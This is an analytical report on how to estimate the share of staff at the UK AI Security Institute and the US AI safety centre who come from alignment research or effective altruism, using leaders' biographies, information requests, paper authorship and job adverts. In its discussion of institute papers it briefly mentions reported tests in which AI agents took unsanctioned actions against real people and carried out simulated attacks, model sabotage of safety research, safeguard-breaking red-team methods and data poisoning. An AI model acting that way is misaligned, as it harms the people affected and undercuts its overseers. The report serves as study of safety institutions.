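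In a less prominent but more useful sentence of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth named five places where team members had worked: Microsoft, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The last three do research on AI safety, so alignment researchers were clearly present from the start. But he did not say how many people had come from each place, and one person may have worked at several. By 2026 the institute's About page described its technical staff only as coming from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs".

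### Why the names stay private

On that page, the institute names six leaders and describes everyone else in groups. Even if it had exactly 100 employees, an outsider who knew only those six careers could not narrow the share of staff from AI alignment and effective altruism to a range smaller than 94 percentage points.

The government publishes much more about the chair than about ordinary staff. DSIT keeps a public register of Hogarth's interests, which includes his spouse's job. The code for board members of public bodies requires him to declare financial and non-financial interests that might conflict with his duties or appear to, so the register could include an unpaid role at an effective altruism charity. The government does not seem to publish a similar register for the institute's researchers.

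Officials have mostly cited privacy when refusing to release information about staff, although the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for national security. Security is still a plausible reason for withholding a full list, because some staff come from intelligence agencies and the institute tests whether AI systems can help people make weapons.

The main privacy rule in the Act is section 40(2). The department explained in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that it protects information about someone other than the requester where disclosure would breach data-protection principles. One of those principles requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and lawfully. The department called the exemption "absolute", which means that once it applies, officials do not have to consider whether the public interest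 favours disclosure, even if a requester argues that voters deserve to know who tests AI systems.

Article 9 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveals "religious or philosophical beliefs". Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the information public.

It is debatable whether effective altruism counts as a philosophical belief under this rule. It involves convictions about what people owe to strangers, but some supporters see it as a research project or a social network. A cautious department would probably treat membership as protected. Alignment research is a type of work, so a record that someone did it does not normally reveal a belief.

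The difference affects each of the three coding rules. The strict count requires a public statement of membership in effective altruism, which may fall under the exception for information people have made public. The employment count uses ordinary facts about jobs, but treating a job at an effective altruism charity as evidence of the employee's beliefs may create protected data. The broad count carries the most legal risk because it can attribute a belief to someone based on a grant or an event.

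American law restricts government records more directly. The Privacy Act of 1974 prohibits federal agencies from keeping records "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". Those rights include freedom of speech and assembly, and courts have long read them to protect freedom of association. The ban exempts records that a statute or the individual expressly authorises, and records relevant to authorised law enforcement.

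A list of which employees at the US centre belong to effective altruism would therefore be hard to justify without each person's permission. A record of their earlier jobs is easier to justify, since agencies need it to judge applicants' qualifications. The Privacy Act limits agencies, so it does not stop a journalist or academic from compiling a list. The UK GDPR can apply to outside researchers, though British law has exemptions for journalism and academic work.

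### Replies to information requests

There seems to be no published request for the number of staff at either institute who came from alignment research or effective altruism. The British government's replies to related requests suggest how it might respond to one.

One reply, *Response: Appointments by exception*, covers people the government hired without the usual open competition. It lists several technical posts at the AI Safety Institute by role and grade, but officials withheld the names. The institute hired some junior specialists this way, but readers cannot trace their careers.

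In September 2024 someone asked the department for the selection criteria, the public cost, and the names or organisations of the guests for the institute's invitation-only conference in San Francisco. The department disclosed only part of this information (DSIT, 2024). Even a full guest list would be weak evidence about staff, since an institute may invite critics as well as supporters.

Another request that month was for the declarations of interest of Matt Clifford and Saul Klein. The requester described them as shareholders in the AI company Faculty who held positions in the department and its agencies. DSIT (2024) again disclosed only part of the information. The requester was asking about possible commercial conflicts, not ties to effective altruism.

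Even a count of staff can reveal who they are when the number is small. The department refused a request about staff at another unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, because so few people met the criteria that others could easily identify them. The US centre would run into this problem sooner than the UK institute because it has fewer staff.

Officials have disclosed more about larger groups. In *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2024) told Parliament that the incubator, another AI unit in the same department, had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff and planned to have 70. The department would find it hard to argue that a similar total for the UK institute would identify anyone.

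The National Archives disclosed that one of its two secondees came from another UK government department and the other from a devolved administration. It withheld the exact organisations because naming them would have identified the people. The UK institute could describe its staff by type of employer in the same way, for example by counting how many came from AI companies, universities, non-profit laboratories and government.

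The department's routine statistics are less helpful because DSIT (2023) publishes staff numbers by grade, full-time equivalents and costs only for the department as a whole. DSIT refused another request, for the numbers of temporary staff and contractors, under section 22 of the Act, which exempts information that officials already intend to publish. This exemption does require them to weigh the public interest.

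New requests about the UK's AI Security Institute should probably go to the Cabinet Office. The institute's page on the government website lists it under that office, although its own About page still names the science department.

### Figures a government could release

The UK institute probably already holds much of what a count would need, because job applications normally list earlier employers. According to its recruitment privacy notice, the AI Security Institute may keep applicants' personal data for a year so that it can consider them for other roles. Staff who handle applications could count the earlier employers of successful candidates without showing the forms to anyone else. Four kinds of figure would help:

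| Figure | Use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in post on a stated date, by role, with secondees shown separately | Gives denominators for technical staff and all staff | Officials must decide how to count part-time and shared posts |
| Staff by type of previous employer | Shows how many came from companies, universities, non-profits and government | Does not separate alignment teams from others at the same employer |
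| Staff who previously held alignment research posts | Gives the employment count for alignment | Needs an agreed list of organisations and teams |
| Answers to an anonymous survey about effective altruism | Comes close to the strict count without naming anyone | Some staff may not answer, or may not trust the promise of anonymity |

A government can protect small groups and still release useful figures. If the institute published every number below five as "fewer than five", that entry would mean a share of at most 4% among 100 technical staff, or at most 13% in a centre of 30 people. The second range is less precise, but far narrower than the bounds an outsider could calculate from a handful of known careers.

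Frequent updates could undo this protection. If an institute reported 24 alignment researchers in March and 25 in April, and only one person joined in between, anyone who knew the new hire's name would learn their background. Publishing once a year and rounding to the nearest five would make such deductions much harder.

The survey figure would be the hardest to get right. A manager who asks staff about their philosophical commitments may alarm them even if the survey is anonymous, so an outside body should run it and participation should be voluntary. But some staff might not answer a voluntary survey. If 60 of 100 answered and 12 said they belonged to effective altruism, the share among all 100 could be between 12% and 52%. American staff would have particular reason to stay silent while the White House attacks the movement.

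## Career histories of named leaders

Geoffrey Irving is the only clear alignment researcher among the six leaders the UK institute listed in March 2025, and Paul Christiano is the only one among the seven leaders in place at the US centre after April 2024. The official biographies do not identify any of these leaders as an effective altruist. Both published leadership lists are now out of date, because Christiano has become a part-time adviser and Irving has announced that he is leaving.

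### The UK leaders in March 2025

The UK institute (AISI) listed six leaders on its team page in March 2025, giving only their names and titles, so the careers in this table come from other sources.

| Leader | Post | Earlier work on record | Alignment background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | None given by the institute | Unknown |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur | No |
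| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Centre for the Governance of AI; OpenAI's governance team | Doubtful |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Research teams at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Professor at the University of Oxford | Doubtful |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Professor at the University of Oxford | Doubtful |

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and the Reflection Team at OpenAI. He is in the strict count because of his own statement and in the employment count because of his DeepMind job. The alignment share is therefore 1 of 6, or 17%, under both rules. Leaving out Hogarth, because a chair is not an employee, would raise it to 1 of 5.

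Leung's earlier work was on governance, meaning the rules and institutions that should control AI. She does not count as an alignment researcher if the term means someone who works on methods for making a system behave as intended. She would count under the wider boundary in *Whose Safety?*, which includes governance researchers.

It is unclear whether Summerfield and Gal count, because a professor's title doesn't show what he studied. If they and Leung all counted, the share would be 4 of 6. Ilott's earlier career could in principle raise it to 5 of 6, although he left the institute for a senior civil service job and nothing suggests that he was ever a researcher. So even when every name is public, the share could be anywhere from 17% to 83%.

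The effective altruism share is 0 of 6 under both the strict and the employment counts, because no official description of these six people includes a statement of membership or a post at an organisation that calls itself part of the movement. Leung is the only one whose employment code might change. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where she had a job, does not describe itself as part of effective altruism on its team page. If it did so elsewhere, the employment count would be 1 of 6, but that still wouldn't show what she believes. Old talks, forum posts or interviews could also change the counts.

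### The US leaders in April 2024

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five people to join Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi in leading the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* has biographies of the five but not of Kelly or Tabassi.

| Leader | Post | Earlier work on record | Alignment background |
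|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | None given in the announcement | Unknown |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | None given in the announcement | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founded the Alignment Research Center; ran an alignment team at OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Defence and intelligence research agencies; University of Southern California | No |
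| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer | Economic Development Administration; government lawyer | No |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Professor of political science at Stanford | No |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI office; NIST; United Nations consultant | No |

Christiano is included in both the strict and employment counts for alignment, so the share is 1 of 7, or 14%. If Kelly and Tabassi both turned out to have alignment backgrounds, it would be 3 of 7, or 43%.

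The count would be 1 of 6 without Reich, who was an adviser. But he took leave from Stanford for the job, so he may have worked more like an employee.

Two of the other leaders might count as having a background in AI safety, though not in alignment. Latonero worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and Russell ran government research programmes on measuring trust and trustworthiness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety covers any research meant to reduce harm from AI, so it might include both men. Counting them would bring the number of leaders with a safety background to three, only one of whom has a background in alignment.

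Christiano's best-known research helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. The Commerce Department calls it a foundational safety technique, but it also made ChatGPT possible. Anyone classifying staff who counted all work on the method as alignment research would therefore include many engineers whose job was to make chatbots more useful.

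The effective altruism share is 0 of 7 under both rules. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* applied the label to Christiano and reported that staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. The strict count excludes this label because it comes from a headline, not from Christiano himself. The employment count lists the Alignment Research Center as an alignment employer rather than an effective altruist one, because the official biography describes its purpose as aligning AI systems with human interests.

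The share is higher among technical leaders on both lists. In the UK, Irving was one of four people (25%) with the title of research director or chief technology officer. In the US, Christiano was one of two people in clearly technical posts, with Tabassi.

### How the source changes the result

A coder could classify Leung differently depending on which page they read. AISI's profile page, *Jade Leung*, gives her title and a link to LinkedIn but no career history, so a coder would record her background as unknown. AISI's *About* page adds that she led the governance team at OpenAI, so a coder would record her as a former AI company employee, with no sign of work at a non-profit.

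GovAI's *Team* page lists her as an affiliate who "helped to co-found and lead GovAI". She spent almost three years as its head of research and partnerships, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and joined the government in October 2023, according to the dates in *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025), an article on the technology news site UKTN. Her job at GovAI matters most for a count of individuals, but her role in creating the organisation also matters for a history of the field.

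Irving's official description is even harder to code. The institute's About page credits him and Summerfield with having "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". A reader can't tell which of them led which team, or whether any of the teams worked on alignment. In February 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* described him as a safety researcher at DeepMind who had spent two years on OpenAI's technical staff. Only his own article names the teams. A coder who used only official pages would find no clear alignment researchers among the six British leaders.

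NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's team at OpenAI, and a testing project for advanced models that later became part of METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The short biography on Christiano's own website leaves out the testing project. NIST had reason to include it, since it had hired him to design and run tests of advanced models.

Job titles can also wrongly suggest a background in alignment. Nate Burnikell became the UK institute's chief strategy officer in August 2026. The government's biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists him as "Head of Safety" in the 2023 taskforce and later as one of the leaders of the institute's research unit. Before that, he worked as a civil servant on the pandemic, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. His safety work took place inside the institute, so it doesn't count as prior experience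 in the field.

UKTN's report of Burnikell's promotion, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, contains a different error. It presented him as a newcomer from the science department, but he had worked for the institute since before it took its present form. Anyone using the article to count outside recruits would have wrongly included him.

### Why Irving joined

Irving's account gives some direct support to the argument that alignment researchers brought governments scarce skills. He wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that every existing technical approach still had important conceptual or experimental milestones to reach. Governments therefore needed a clear view of the risks while researchers worked on solutions.

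He also thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team. He argued that all areas of safety were short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one said the institute was the better choice. He had also grown uneasy at AI companies because safety research there can speed up AI development.

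His arrival seems to have changed what the institute studied. When he started in April 2024, most of its technical work was testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. While deciding whether to join, he had asked what he would do if others were already covering the tests, and when asked for his own ideas, he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and in particular on the risk of losing control of an AI system.

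A headcount counts Irving the same as a newly hired engineer, though he had far more say over the research. People who worry about capture could point out that a leader with an alignment background steered public money towards a subject that alignment researchers care about. But the government had already made loss of control one of the institute's four areas in 2023, before he started.

He does not mention effective altruism in the article. Many people outside the movement also want to reduce the risks of AI, so coding him as an effective altruist on that basis would be a guess. The article is also partly a recruitment notice, since it ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

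In a later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the institute his favourite job to date. He wrote that he had never worked anywhere so uniformly full of people "taking AI seriously and trying to make the world a better place". That description could apply to people from medicine or code breaking as easily as to effective altruists, and it does not show where his colleagues had worked before.

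### Changes up to late 2026

The UK institute has had three directors, none with a recorded job in alignment. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and describes his appointment as cementing the institute's focus on national security. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete took over. De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. Before that, he founded a company that helped households with their bills.

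Irving was the institute's chief scientist by June 2026. By then he had announced that he would soon move back to California for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research. The institute's About page did not list Gal that month, but that alone does not prove he had left. Leung has divided her time between the institute and the prime minister's office since August 2025, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

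The combined list of leaders named in June and appointed in August, excluding the advisory board, has six people: de Zoete, Burnikell, Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Hogarth. This assumes that nobody else left over the summer. Only Irving came from alignment, so the alignment share is 1 of 6 before his departure and 0 of 5 after it.

| Leadership list | Alignment, strict and employment counts | Alignment, if every doubtful or unknown case counted | EA, strict and employment counts |
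|---|---|---|---|
| US, April 2024 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 of 7 |
| UK, March 2025 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 of 6 |
| UK, August 2026, with Irving | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 6 |
| UK, August 2026, without Irving | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 |

The US centre has changed leaders more often. Kelly secured agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, then left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025)). Chris Fall took over in April 2026, after Collin Burns's brief tenure, and resigned that July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop identified the acting director as Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST.

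Christiano gave up his leadership post in 2026 but stayed on as an adviser. In July he described himself on his website as a technical adviser to the centre and its former technical lead, so Transformer's description of him that month as the centre's head of AI safety seems to have been out of date. He was also running the Alignment Research Center again. The podcast host Rob Wiblin dates his time as head of safety to "2024 to 2026" in an introduction to Christiano's lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). No exact date for the change seems to be public.

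In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation announced that he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations in his work as a government adviser. He had joined the US institute to design and run such evaluations. In November, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) still listed him as a senior technical adviser to the centre.

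A count of everyone connected with the centre would include Christiano both before and after this change, but he has said the advisory work takes one day a week. In a centre with 30 full-time staff, weighting the count by hours would cut his contribution to the alignment share from about 3% to less than 1%.

Kelly chaired the international network that links the institutes until she resigned. At a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, its members chose Ilott to replace her, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Neither Irving nor Christiano has chaired the network. These lists can't be generalized to institutes in countries such as Japan and South Korea, whose leaders come from different civil services, universities and companies.

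### Why leaders cannot stand for all staff

There are too few named leaders to support an estimate for the rest of the staff. The UK institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. If it now has 200 people, six leaders are 3% of them. Even if those six were a random sample and one were an alignment researcher, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alignment researchers among all staff would run from below 1% to 64%.

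Governments fill leadership posts by function, so named leaders are not a random sample of institute staff. An institute needs people to run it, deal with other governments and direct its research, and alignment researchers mainly compete for the research job. If a list has one head of safety and six other posts, about one in seven of the leaders will tend to come from alignment, however many alignment researchers are on the research team.

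Ministers also choose leaders partly for their reputations. When Irving joined, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that the institute needed "the world's top AI safety talent". Raimondo described her appointees as "the best in their fields". People from alignment probably have an advantage when ministers want a famous safety researcher and a disadvantage when they want an experienced public servant. These effects may partly cancel out, but the lists alone are not enough to tell by how much.

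One departure can also sharply change the share of leaders with an alignment background, even when the staff as a whole has hardly changed. Suppose 30 of the UK institute's 200 staff, including Irving, have that background. When he leaves, the share among leaders falls from 17% to zero, but the share among all staff stays at about 15%.

Leaders may influence the share of staff who come from AI alignment and effective altruism through the people they attract. Irving's article invited other safety researchers to follow him into government, and some may have done so. To find out, the institute would have to ask recruits why they applied, or compare the earlier employers of people hired before and after he arrived.

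Public records cover leaders in much more detail than other staff. Burnikell's official biography goes back to an undergraduate internship, but information about other staff often appears only when they leave. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation described the work of Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal at the UK institute, because it had hired her as its chief executive from October 2026. AI non-profits announce such appointments, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to publicise an analyst's return, so a list of known former staff would overrepresent people with ties to the AI safety community.

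## Authors of the institutes' research papers

Research papers name some of the institutes' technical staff and often show what those people worked on before. They leave out most policy and operations staff, and anyone whose work is secret, so the share of authors who come from AI alignment or effective altruism can be well above or below the share among all staff. No published study seems to have counted the authors at either institute by background.

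### From a set of papers to a share

A count of the people working at the institutes in late 2026 might use papers from the previous twelve months, because a longer period includes more people who have left. But a paper's date can be unclear. In November 2024, AISI announced a template for arguing that an AI system cannot carry out serious cyber-attacks, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases, lists it as a 2025 paper. The choice of date could change a count for 2025 by up to seven authors.

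The set should include preprints, which are papers put online before or without peer review. None of the work on alignment safety cases cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* had been through formal peer review, probably because the field moves quickly. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their study, partly because the same work can appear both as a preprint and at a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers, since new safety research often appears only there. For the institutes, leaving preprints out would drop a whole line of alignment work, and matching titles would catch most of the repeats.

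The next step is to list every author who gives the institute as an affiliation. A coder has to open the papers to do this, because ready-made databases are of limited use. ETO's *ai safety*, a page of research statistics, counts articles from 2019 to 2024 by organisation, but ETO warns that some articles have no information on where their authors worked.

Many names on the institutes' research papers belong to outsiders. The UK institute studied data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It also paid the research organisation Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating AI research, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project was funding 60 projects elsewhere. People who write papers with the institute's money are not its staff. Acknowledgements are not much help in identifying staff either. *An alignment safety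 case sketch based on debate* (2025) thanks eight people for comments without indicating where any of them work.

Some authors give two affiliations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compares the output of companies and universities, checked whether any of these affiliations was on its list, then assigned each such author to a single institution. It credited institutions with fractions of a paper, so an institution with two of a paper's ten authors received 0.2. Fractions are a good measure of an institution's research output, but a staff count should count each person once, however many papers they wrote, and mark part-time professors separately.

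For each remaining name, the coder looks for papers the person wrote before joining, reads a sample and applies the three coding rules. A keyword filter would not help. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used one that included "security", "testing" and "risk", and it would match nearly everything the UK institute publishes.

Papers are much better evidence of an alignment background than of an effective altruism background, because they show what someone studied, while technical papers rarely mention the writer's views on charity. An old affiliation might show that someone worked at an effective altruism organisation, but that would matter only for the employment count.

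Papers can also miss relevant jobs. One member of the UK institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had been a software engineer at Microsoft and an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists both jobs. The internship would qualify for the employment count if it was paid, but someone relying on papers would find it only if it had led to one.

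### The closest published studies

*What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students, comes closest to a study of this kind. The students collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and mapped who had co-written papers with whom. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors by how much they linked others. Most of those with more than one affiliation had changed employers mid-career.

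The study covers the whole field and has no separate figures for institute staff. Its selection method would also distort a staff count. The students began with landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. A commenter objected that this selects whatever those communities treat as their canon. Few government papers on hacking would appear on such lists, so the method would mostly find staff whose work alignment researchers already read.

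Another commenter thought the collection was too small and pointed to about 185 papers with contributions from MATS alone. The students replied that trainees, and mentors borrowed from universities and companies, may list their university or company as their affiliation. Someone coding by affiliation would then record a trainee with months of full-time alignment training as an ordinary graduate student. In a staff count, this error would make the alignment share too low.

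Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worked on a larger scale, studying 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, but they classified papers and did not trace careers. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell in the category with little or no engagement. That fits Roytburg and Miller's results, in which papers were easier to assign to a field than people were. In their data, 78% of authors had only one paper, which gives a coder little evidence for classifying them.

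A person's co-authors are an unreliable guide for filling such gaps. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the collaborations in their author network joined people in the same category, but the network left out everyone with a single paper, and those are the people a coder would need to classify this way. The method would also fail at an institute that puts security specialists and alignment researchers on the same project.

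### Three UK papers as an illustration

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists who wrote three safety-case papers connected with the UK institute: the debate paper, which deals with alignment, the cyber-attack template, and a paper on safeguards against misuse. These papers are examples rather than a representative sample. All three belong to a line of work that Geoffrey Irving promoted at the institute, so they probably overrepresent people close to him.

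The three author lists contain 17 entries but only 14 different people, because three people worked on both the debate paper and the cyber-attack template. If a coder has so far traced only the careers of the institute's leaders, Irving, an author of two of the papers, is the only one of the 14 known to have an alignment background.

| Paper | Authors | Known alignment background | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
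|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: safety case based on debate | 4 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Cyber security: template on inability to attack | 7 | 1 | 14% | 100% |
| Safeguards: example case on misuse | 6 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| All three, each person counted once | 14 | 1 | 7% | 100% |

The minimum ranges from 0% to 25% across the three papers, even though the coder knows the same single fact for each. The minimum is calculated as if nobody else has the background, which is probably wrong, especially for the alignment paper.

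Counting repeat authors more than once would also raise the minimum for all three papers from 7% to 12% (2 of 17), because Irving would count twice. Any count of entries gives prolific authors more weight, which moves the share towards their backgrounds.

The table also includes outside co-authors, because the appendix to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* credits organisations for whole papers without giving each person's affiliation. If three of the cyber-attack template's seven authors worked elsewhere, the minimum for that paper would rise from 14% to 25%. If outside co-authors came from alignment organisations, including them could instead inflate the share.

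### How the choice of field changes the share

Judging by titles, alignment is a small part of what the UK institute publishes. AISI's blog lists 41 posts from 1 January to 26 October 2026, many of them about new papers. Ten of the post titles include "cyber" and two include "alignment". A sample of only the alignment work would cover a narrow and unusual part of the institute.

Titles are only a rough guide to what a post is about, however. One of the ten cyber posts reports that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test, which is a failure of alignment as well as of security. One of the two alignment posts announces grants. Another post, on how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, has neither "cyber" nor "alignment" in its title but could reasonably go in either group.

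Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff, 30 of whom have an alignment background. If most of those 30 work in its alignment and control teams, where people publish twice as often as in the other teams, they could make up more than 30% of its papers' authors.

| Team | Staff | Staff with the background | Authors | Authors with the background | Share among authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 30 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 67% |
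| All other teams | 70 | 10 | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Whole institute | 100 | 30 | 52 | 20 | 38% |

The true share of staff who come from AI alignment and effective altruism is 30%. A study of alignment papers alone would give 67%, and a study of all the other papers would give 14%. A complete list of authors gives 38%, which is still too high because the alignment teams supply nearly half of the authors but less than a third of the staff.

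Weighting each team by its number of staff corrects this. Two-thirds of 30 people is 20 and one-seventh of 70 is 10, which gives the correct total of 30 out of 100. The correction works only if, within each team, people who publish are as likely to have the background as those who don't. It also requires the size of each team, which the UK institute does not publish. Without the team sizes, an outsider who found that 20 of the 52 authors had the background could say only that the share among all 100 staff was between 20% and 68%.

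### Staff who rarely appear as authors

Engineers often produce software instead of papers. The UK institute has released Inspect, a platform for testing AI models, as well as tools for studying how AI agents behave and a playbook of its engineering methods. Including the named contributors to such projects would count more engineers, but outsiders can also contribute to open-source software. Policy staff mostly write advice for ministers and agreements with companies or other governments, and the public seldom learns who drafted them.

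Secrecy probably hides more of the work on weapons and hacking than of the work on alignment, so author lists, like other public records, are likely to overrepresent alignment researchers. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the ten cyber titles show that plenty of security work is published. Published results that don't name their authors also add nobody to the count.

Affiliations on papers lag behind job moves. A researcher who leaves the institute in March may still appear under its name in a paper published in September, while someone who joins in March may spend the rest of the year publishing work from an earlier job. An author list therefore shows the staff as they were several months earlier, and at a fast-growing institute it will omit many recent recruits. Checking names against current profiles removes some of the people who have left, but it does not find newcomers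 who have not published yet.

An alignment paper that someone wrote while at the institute doesn't count as earlier experience, just as Nate Burnikell's safety work there didn't. In February 2026, the UK institute's red team published a method for breaking the safeguards of AI models, and in April it published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. A security specialist could have joined for the first kind of work and learned the second on the job. If that person were counted as coming from alignment, the share would rise whenever managers moved existing staff to alignment projects.

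Joining dates are seldom public, so a coder may have to use the date of someone's first paper with the institute's affiliation, which is often many months later than the real date. Anything the person published between joining and that first paper needs checking, because it may describe work done at the institute or in their previous job.

### The halt to US publications

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. The centre continued to test models internally. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times.

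On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint study of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AP reported in November that the American institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking in August why the reports had ended.

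The halt's effect on the public record depends on whether the centre would have named staff on its reports. Any report's subject gives some idea of the skills the centre is using, but only a signed report also shows who works there and adds names to an author count. Suppose outsiders had identified 12 of 30 staff from papers by June. If five of the 12 then left and were replaced by five newcomers who published nothing, outsiders would know the careers of only seven current staff. The range of possible values for the share from AI alignment and effective altruism would widen from 60 percentage points to 77. Outsiders might not notice, because people don't announce their departures in research papers.

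Other documents that might have helped are also missing. White House officials told the centre to take down a May announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, which is a good reason for anyone compiling a staff record to save copies of pages as they find them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Analysts told the Journal that the centre would probably stop sharing its findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. In that case, a count of American authors would mostly cover people who worked at the centre before the middle of 2026.

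## Job adverts and the difference between technical and policy roles

The UK institute requires research experience in AI safety, security or alignment for some technical posts and treats it as a bonus for others. The share of staff with an alignment background therefore probably varies widely between teams, which a single figure for the whole institute would hide. Job adverts also cover strategy posts, which research papers mostly miss. But adverts describe the candidates an employer wants, who may differ from the people it hires. None of the British adverts compared below mentions effective altruism, so they are little help in estimating how many staff come from it.

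### Technical staff and everyone else

The AI Security Institute describes the backgrounds of its two main groups of staff separately. It says its technical staff come from companies, non-profit laboratories and universities, while its policy, operations and strategy teams have experience in No. 10 (the prime minister's office), the national security community, start-ups and large companies. Only the technical description mentions non-profit laboratories, the category that would cover most alignment organisations. Both descriptions are too short to rule out exceptions, such as a policy adviser who once worked for an effective altruism charity.

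According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other roles must meet civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain. An alignment researcher from California could therefore move to London for a research job, but usually not for a policy one. Most technical salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, while a strategy post advertised in 2026 paid £44,620 to £52,090.

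In its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert, the AI Security Institute told applicants that the team was "not looking for a particular CV". The one essential condition was wanting to reduce the risks that advanced AI poses to people and society. The first interview covers experience and motivation, and the second includes standard civil service questions about communication, decisions and working at pace.

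An effective altruist who worries about AI would meet that condition, but so would a civil servant who worries about fraud and has never heard of effective altruism. The condition matters for the capture argument because it selects people partly for their goals. Counting earlier jobs would not show any effect this selection has on the institute's outlook.

The adviser would also work alongside researchers in the Societal Impacts team, so counting the whole team as technical would misclassify the adviser.

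### What each technical team asks for

Adverts from six technical teams in 2026 show a wide spread:

| Team | AI safety experience | Main requirement | Outside partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Red Team | Essential, but a security project also qualifies | A substantial research project on advanced language models | Anthropic |
| Model Transparency | One of two accepted routes | Safety expertise, or wider research on advanced language models | METR, FAR and AI companies |
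| Misuse Red Team (safeguards) | Optional | Language-model research and peer-reviewed papers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Gray Swan |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Interest is enough | Python and experience of security testing | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Chem-Bio (virologist) | Optional | Doctoral-level biology and experience of assessing biosecurity risks | None |
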